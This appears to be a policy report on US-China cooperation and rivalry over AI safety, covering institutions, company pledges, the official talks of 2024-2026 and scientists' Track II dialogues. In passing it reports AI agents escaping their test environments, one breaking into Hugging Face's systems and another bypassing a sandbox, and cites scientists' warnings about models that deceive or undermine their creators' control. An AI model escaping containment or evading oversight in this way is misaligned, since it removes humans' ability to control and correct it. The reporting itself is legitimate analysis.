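The network includes Tsinghua University, the main Chinese testing bodies and, more surprisingly, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry and whose work includes coordinating the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may be there to provide support services, or to argue for development against the members who care most about safety.

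In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and its English name put "safety" before "development", reversing the order in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind it are sincere, but that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. That would explain why it was launched in Paris but given no power to test anyone's models.

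### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, signed safety commitments written by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. The commitments include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous answers. They resemble commitments that developers from several countries had signed in Seoul that May, when Zhipu was at first the only Chinese signatory. Singer and colleagues consider the Chinese commitments a success for people who had spent years bringing such ideas to China. China Media Project points out that ten of the seventeen companies also contributed to the standards that put socialist values first, so they may have understood "safety" in that sense.

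A company's signature on a safety pledge is weak evidence of how it tests its models. Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge, and its later model GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack-building tasks in CAISI's tests. This doesn't break the pledge, which was to set thresholds for serious risk and act on them, but it shows how much freedom such a pledge leaves companies.

People in China's AI industry disagree about the dangers, and some are complacent. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". She also cites Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans talk about, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model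 to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AI that matches people at most work, but not yet in AI that far surpasses them. If he is right, they would worry less about losing control of it.

### China's appeal to poorer countries

Chinese officials often discuss safety together with a complaint about who owns AI. Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Wang and Jiang of Fudan University add that the same few countries and companies dominate standard-setting, while many developing countries struggle with poor infrastructure and high costs. On this view, rules that the leaders write for themselves would make their advantage permanent, and countries with no say in those rules would bear risks they did not help create.

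China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in 2026 as a response to the wishes of the Global South, its term for developing countries. Chinese proposals offer these countries computing power, training and simple applications. The complaint has merit, and it also suits China, whose companies would supply much of the help. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that some people in Washington see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

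TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists foreign export controls among AI safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese negotiator could therefore present the removal of American chip controls as a safety measure, which an American negotiator would see as a trade demand.

### The American record

The Trump administration at first played down the dangers. It rescinded the previous administration's order on AI in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

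The tone changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model exposed vulnerabilities in software. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China. In June the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao reads them as placing AI safety firmly within national security, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and the evaluation of frontier models. The timing suggests that Mythos contributed a good deal to this shift, since a security official can act more easily on a working demonstration of hacking than on an argument about future machines.

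Mythos caused concern in China as well. In May, a leading state think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited it as an example of risks that had become global. By September, the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, was warning that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's own critical infrastructure. Mythos made both governments take AI more seriously, but Washington worried that criminals might get hold of such a model, while Chen worried about the models that American companies already had.

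That summer, agents from both countries escaped their test environments. OpenAI's broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British testing sandbox.

None of this made the White House willing to slow down. In September, when some lawmakers and technology executives were calling for a slower pace, Trump replied that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also reports that he compared predictions of disaster with climate change and other supposed hoaxes. Two months later, after meeting Xi, he said that they agreed on some "joint guardrails". Neither remark is enough to establish a settled policy.

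The administration has been steadier in refusing international control. Trump told the United Nations in September that such control was a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accepted talks with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Serious arguments support this position. An international regulator would give rivals a say over the technology in which America leads, and would bind governments that obey rules more tightly than governments that cheat. A country that means to use its lead for safety must also keep that lead. Someone can accept these arguments and still think AI is dangerous, so the refusal doesn't by itself prove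 indifference, though the talk of hoaxes is harder to reconcile with concern.

Since Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, the binding American rules come from the states:

- **California** has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- **New York** will require published frameworks from January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
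- **Illinois** will add yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These laws address catastrophic risk more directly than China's content rules do, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

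The federal government may yet weaken the state laws. On 29 September Trump signed an order giving federal regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence", as part of an attempt to bring state rules under federal oversight. On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia joined a voluntary safety agreement with the White House, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If a similar voluntary arrangement replaced the state laws, American developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

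### Why Chinese observers doubt Washington

Many Chinese writers suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, because an agreed pause would preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began, and the American president says openly that he intends to keep that lead.

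Xiao makes the case more carefully. She argues that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding sanctions and controls. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, amid claims that they had copied abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals double standards. Xiao also criticizes her own government, which she says has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is open to exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, but says in *AI Safety in China* that China would not accept "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US".

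Others think that the Americans neglect safety at home. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who is to blame if AI escapes control, argued that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and cited the escape of OpenAI's agents as proof. One accident is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI disclosed it and a Chinese model escaped its own sandbox weeks later. The charge of neglect is also hard to reconcile with the other Chinese complaint, that Americans invent the dangers to hold China back, because ignoring invented dangers would not be reckless. Different Americans could be guilty of each, but a Chinese official who believes both complaints will find it hard to say what evidence of American sincerity would satisfy him.

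### What has either side given up?

Moonshot made the clearest sacrifice of any Chinese company when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Leaving material out is a sensible method for an open-weight model because users have no separate safeguard to strip away, though someone with enough data could try to teach the model the skill again. It was a real sacrifice, since skill at finding flaws in software also helps customers who defend it. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and then published the weights of a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

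American companies have restricted what their models will do for users, and these restrictions have also sent at least one legitimate user to a Chinese competitor. The Straits Times reports that when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, it found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work and turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Losing users this way can make a company question whether to restrict its models if its competitors don't.

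Both governments have accepted only limited sacrifices for AI safety. Chinese regulators do place burdens on developers before release, but largely to maintain political control. American states have imposed modest duties on developers, which the federal government may override. The United States gives up sales when it restricts chip exports, but it does so to protect its lead. Trump has ruled out slowing AI development, and Beijing treats calls for a slowdown as a trap. Neither government has stopped its companies from publishing the weights of capable models.

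## What have the two governments tried?

Officials from the United States and China have held two known rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed it at several summits. So far they have agreed in writing that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should have a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

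### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, during the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC). Researchers at Fudan University trace the government dialogue on AI to that meeting. According to the White House, the two presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. They did not announce a promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, which some newspapers had expected.

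Biden's officials wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI without loosening the chip controls they had tightened a month earlier. Xi told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions were harming China's legitimate interests. The two governments agreed to hold talks without settling whether the talks would cover those controls.

The talks took six months to arrange. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. American officials said beforehand that they did not expect a joint statement and would not negotiate over their technology restrictions.

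Afterwards each government published its own account of the talks. Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. Both called the talks constructive, but they held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

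According to American accounts, the problem was that Washington sent technical experts to talk about the risks of advanced models, while Beijing sent diplomats who talked about export controls. The Chinese statement confirms that the controls came up. But the contrast between experts and diplomats was less clear, because officials from China's planning agency also took part and the two Americans in charge were policy officials. The usual account of the Geneva talks is American, because Beijing does not appear to have published its own explanation of how it chose its delegation or why the talks stopped.

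A Chinese official could describe the talks differently. The United States was restricting China's supply of advanced chips and had refused to negotiate over those restrictions, yet it wanted China to discuss the risks of its most advanced models. On the day of the talks, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods. Sending diplomats to complain would have been an understandable response, and Chinese engineers might have arrived with the same instructions. The choice of delegates probably limited what the two sides could discuss, but a single meeting with so many possible causes of failure can't show that this choice was the main cause.

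### One sentence on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The United States, Britain and France had said much the same in 2022, but China had been more reluctant. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. That September, at a conference in Seoul, it did not endorse a declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons and that about sixty countries supported. Xi's agreement in Lima therefore changed China's public position, and it came from a leaders' meeting while officials were making little progress.

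Both sides probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. The promise does not cover AI that analyses radar signals or recommends a response, although a president with a few minutes to decide might rely heavily on such a system. Neither government can inspect the other's command centres to check whether it is keeping the promise. Even so, this is the only limit on the use of AI that both governments have clearly accepted in writing.

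### The Beijing summit and Bessent's "protocol"

The official AI talks did not resume in the first year of Trump's second term. In May 2026 he went to Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. By then, US officials were worried that criminals might get hold of models like Anthropic's Mythos.

Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This was a modest and sensible first aim because it did not require either government to restrain itself. Bessent also said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, and that he did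 not want to stifle innovation.

Beijing described the same conversations more broadly. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, and he did not mention a protocol or criminals. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him calling the countries "two leading AI powers" that should promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

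China was also the first to announce the dialogue formally. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet done so, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. This fits the two sides' incentives, since a dialogue between equals gave China the recognition it wanted, while an American administration that had promised to win the AI race had less reason to advertise one. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

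The word Bessent used, "protocol", can mean anything from a binding agreement to a list of tips. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September do not use it and refer instead to exchanging views.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), these would be the first under Trump. The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

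The Chinese state news agency Xinhua put AI in the headline of *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) but gave it only one short sentence in the article, after three paragraphs on the economic talks. Bessent, however, told reporters that the meeting had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

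His main request was a hotline for warnings. Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The proposal had an advantage over the protocol, because each government could agree to it without revealing how it tests models or accepting any limit on them.

Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more room to cooperate, and that each should play to its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He probably had American chip controls in mind. He also proposed continuing the dialogue, working together to prevent the misuse of AI, and keeping the technology under human control. Xinhua also reported that Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

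### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account late on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which match almost word for word apart from the details below.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
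| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The similarity suggests that negotiators agreed on the text and that each government then inserted its own term. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not support this claim.

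For now the difference is mostly one of style, but it could come to affect which accidents officials report. Trump has told federal regulators to define the term. If they reserve it for the most advanced systems, an American official might see no duty to report an accident with an ordinary model, even if a Chinese official would count it as an AI incident.

Neither passage defines "incident". Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Officials would need to know, for instance, whether to report a model that escaped a laboratory's test environment but did no damage. The channel's purpose was much less clear than that of a nuclear hotline, though some commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

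The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The article described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. An accident with a military AI system might therefore fall under the AI safety channel, the military one, or both. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials and militaries could make the relationship more durable than one based on friendship between two presidents.

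China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made the AI agreement sound a little more ambitious than its text. He said in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which is close to what Bessent had wanted in May. In the published passages, the governments commit only to exchange views and set up a channel, so neither could easily hold the other to Wang's version.

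### What each side wanted by November

The two governments still disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. On 23 October, Wang Yi told two American visitors, the Asia Society's co-chair John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that guarding against risks was not enough. He wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The White House had already ruled that out and had asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports.

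On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

This went further than keeping dangerous models from criminals, because it also covered what each country's own companies do to test models before release and the risk of a misunderstanding between systems, which would involve the two states directly. But Bessent was describing an exchange of methods and did not propose that either government require its companies to use them. He added that the countries should have no illusions about their differences. Trump had been more doubtful in September, when he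 said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two governments' aims overlap on human control, misuse by third parties and avoiding misunderstandings. They disagree over global rules, which China wants and the United States refuses, and over chips, which the United States keeps out of the AI talks and China considers part of the subject. Talks can make progress on the shared aims without settling the disagreements, provided neither side makes one a condition of the other.

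### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some guardrails for AI, but he did not explain what these were. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum", while other reports call them "joint". Trump also said that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into its definition.

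Bessent was more specific the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he listed the agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements. He first described it as an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

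The first promise would require a person to take part whenever an air defence system fired at an incoming missile or a drone picked a target. The second would require a human only to order the start of a large operation, which is how almost every army already works. Even the stricter promise leaves open what involvement means, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice is involved in each decision but has little control over it.

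Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate better, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Xi's proposal covers AI of every kind, and the account does not mention military decisions or guardrails. Xinhua lists things that both sides agreed on, such as drawing up an action plan for their relationship, but AI is not among them. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". By November, then, Chinese state media were willing to use Trump's term when reporting his words, though they kept "AI" for Xi's.

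The presidents may well have agreed in conversation to something like what Bessent described, which would fit Xi's public statements and what he had accepted on nuclear weapons two years earlier. But neither government included the military agreement in a written statement after the talks, whereas both had recorded the nuclear agreement in 2024. A Chinese commander therefore has no published text to follow, and an American diplomat alleging a breach would have to cite a television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

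Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how the leaders' other remarks that day differed. Trump can consistently accept a few promises to one rival while refusing rules that bind everyone. But his refusal means that any agreement between the two countries will probably remain bilateral and small, at least while he is president.

### Did the November round take place?

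It is unclear whether the round that the governments had promised for November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. AI came up between the presidents there, and American officials could count that as the next exchange, since the September text did not specify who had to meet or for how long. Neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session on AI.

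The state of the incident channel is equally uncertain. Nearly seven weeks after the announcement, Bessent described it in his speech as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Confirming that it works would require knowing at least which office answers on each side and whether anyone has sent a test message. Governments may keep such details private, so the lack of confirmation doesn't show that the channel has failed, but it would be wrong to count it as a working safeguard.

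The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### Who should lead the talks?

The Geneva and New York talks differed in the rank of the officials who led them as well as in subject. A department head from the Chinese foreign ministry and two American officials below cabinet level led the Geneva talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the New York talks. He Lifeng also attended the presidents' meetings in Washington and Shenzhen, according to Xinhua. He Lifeng and Bessent could take a proposal almost directly to the two presidents, who would make the decision.

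The officials' seniority seems to have helped the 2026 talks move quickly. In New York on a Sunday, the Americans pressed for an incident channel, and the White House announced it that Friday. The 2024 Geneva talks ended without a publicly known agreement on next steps. The comparison is not quite fair, since a state visit in 2026 gave both sides a deadline and a reason to have something to announce. A channel that defines no terms is also easy to agree on quickly.

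Bessent and He Lifeng can authorise meetings between technical staff, but people who test AI models have to decide what counts as an incident, what a useful warning contains and which test results laboratories can compare. The published accounts of the New York talks name trade negotiators and don't show whether anyone who tests models attended. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would need staff from CAISI, the American testing centre, and from Chinese bodies such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

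The Geneva talks are evidence that having experts on only one side is not enough. Some take them as proof that technical talks with China do not work, but if the American account is right, the Chinese delegation had neither the knowledge to discuss model testing nor the authority to agree on it. A more promising arrangement would have senior officials settle the agenda and participants in advance, and let technical staff from both sides meet between summits. It is reasonable to expect this to work better than the earlier formats, but the governments have not yet tried it.

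### Does it help to tie AI to trade?

The trade negotiations give the two governments frequent meetings at which they can discuss AI. They want tariff cuts, farm sales and supplies of rare earths, the metals that many electronics need, so their officials keep meeting even when relations are poor. Talks about AI alone had no such incentives behind them after Geneva, and they lapsed. Both sides also risk losing the benefits of trade if they walk out.

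A trade dispute could stop the talks on AI safety. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks over an unrelated dispute. In September the presidents extended the trade truce by only two months, and Reuters reported after Shenzhen that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce would probably have to wait for Miami. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the unfinished tariff deal and new American curbs on AI chips as tests of how long the goodwill can last.

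In November, on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The presidents still met on Thursday and discussed AI. Bessent said the next day that competition would not affect the military agreement. One round of chip restrictions did not end the talks, but Beijing may have been protecting the tariff deal more than the AI dialogue, and might react differently once that deal is done or has collapsed.

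Trade officials may also be tempted to use safety as leverage. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are at the centre of the export controls, attended the summits in both Beijing and Washington. Bessent negotiates on AI safety, speaks publicly about which chips China may buy, and says the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator who hears all this from one person will find it hard to believe that safety and chips are separate subjects.

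Moving the AI talks out of the trade negotiations would not solve that problem. The Geneva talks were separate from trade, and the Chinese delegation still raised export controls. Wherever the officials meet, they will have to decide whether to discuss chips, agree to set them aside, or let each side state its complaint and move on. The last option requires the least and may be enough for a first technical meeting.

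## What have scientists and former officials achieved outside government?

The two governments held no official AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026, but scientists, scholars and former officials from both countries kept meeting. They agreed on proposals for red lines, emergency plans and safety tests, and similar ideas later appeared in official policy. It is much harder to establish whether the meetings caused governments to adopt those ideas.

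### How a Track II dialogue works

In a Track II dialogue, a host institution on each side usually brings a team of former officials, scientists and other specialists. For example, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), two charities, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the talks, and the teams met in neutral countries.

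The talks are closed so that participants can try out an idea without committing their governments or employers to it. Some follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this gives governments "total deniability". Officials can adopt a proposal if they like it, or point out that private citizens wrote it if they don't.

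Edelman adds that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders for these. The outsiders try to get a short statement or list of recommendations to someone in power. Some brief officials in person, while others depend on members who already have access, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who advises China's State Council. "Track 1.5" dialogues also include serving officials. Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society took part in one in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, as MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) records.

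### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial meetings about extreme AI risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs them and, according to the IDAIS website, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

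The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Their statement mattered mostly because prominent scientists from both China and the West signed it.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic, but it is easy for hosts to express enthusiasm.

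Six months later, in Venice, they turned to the question of who would enforce such limits. They called AI safety a "global public good" and made three proposals, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) sets out in detail:

- **Emergency preparedness:** national safety authorities would coordinate through an international body, report incidents and draw up contingency plans.
- **Safety assurance:** developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. Countries could eventually check each other's enforcement, and open their markets only to those that complied.
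- **Independent research:** governments and others would pay for work on safety and on ways to verify what developers and states claim.

In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) judged these proposals practical and unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal what Western developers could do. He convenes Track II meetings, so he has some stake in their success.

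The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, was about deception by AI systems. The scientists wanted developers to test advanced models before and after release, and they wanted red lines that outsiders could verify. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, because adding safeguards afterwards may not be enough.

The London meeting, in April 2026, dealt with more immediate dangers. The scientists predicted that within a year criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state. Their statement appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It includes these proposals:

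- Governments and developers would set thresholds for cyber ability. A model that reached one would have to pass tests, and perhaps wait, before wider release. A legal compact would make this binding.
- Vetted defenders would get early access to such models, so that they could repair software before attackers found the flaws.
- Developers of open-weight models would filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.
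- Governments would make it compulsory to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen.

The signatories gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. These proposals are much easier for an official to act on than a ban on AI that seeks power, and they concern a danger that both governments already wanted to discuss.

The Beijing red lines have not held well. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". In London they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Two years after Z.ai's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, the company's GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks in the American government's tests. The scientists had no way to enforce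 their limits, and companies in both countries kept building more capable models.

### Talks among policy specialists

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks focus more on the risk that AI could lead the two countries into a war neither wants. They had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists results including parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. The glossaries are a modest achievement, but they are useful because the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security".

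Ryan Hass, another former official in the American team, describes progress as jagged, in that several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a good deal. This is plausible, but it makes a slow dialogue hard to tell from a failing one while the talks continue.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a broader dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains the participants' unusually specific recommendations on AI. They wanted the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, protected from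 changes in the wider relationship. They thought making the two countries' testing methods compatible was more realistic than writing uniform standards.

The same participants recommended permits for less sensitive chips, Chinese batteries for American data centres and trials of Chinese robots in American factories. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association. A suspicious official in Washington could easily take the safety proposals for part of a trade agenda, though economic interests don't make the proposals wrong. The two governments' published agreements contain no promise not to interfere with data centres.

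### Shared evidence and ordinary research

Scientists can also help by agreeing on the facts. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. He and his colleagues had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback.

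China is on the published list of countries that nominated a panel member. The United States is not, but American scientists still take part. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Russell, Yao and Zhang as contributors. The report therefore gives experts from both countries a common account of the evidence.

The report has also been useful to people planning official talks. Xiao, who leads the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, suggested in August 2026 that the two governments organise their agenda around the report's three categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Singer wrote in 2024 that the scientific panel the United Nations was then planning built on the report. This is a fairly clear case of scientists' work contributing to an official institution, but the step was a small one because governments had asked for the report.

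Singapore is another meeting place. Its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, in May 2026, included researchers from Fudan University and Huawei. The resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is meant to get governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

Most contact between American and Chinese researchers has no diplomatic purpose. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has supplied more co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017 than any other foreign country, though most of these papers have no foreign co-authors. A paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country.

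These figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they cover little of the period since the United States introduced broad chip controls in October 2022. Xiao writes that researchers from the two countries now have fewer opportunities to meet. If she is right, the relationship is less healthy than the older figures suggest.

Joint work also spreads AI capabilities along with safety methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in China in 1998. In 2015 its researchers introduced residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical and greatly advanced AI capabilities around the world.

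### What influence can be shown?

No official in either government appears to have publicly credited a dialogue for any of the agreements on AI. Such a statement would be the best evidence of influence. Without one, the evidence is limited to who met whom, who helped write which text, and which idea came first.

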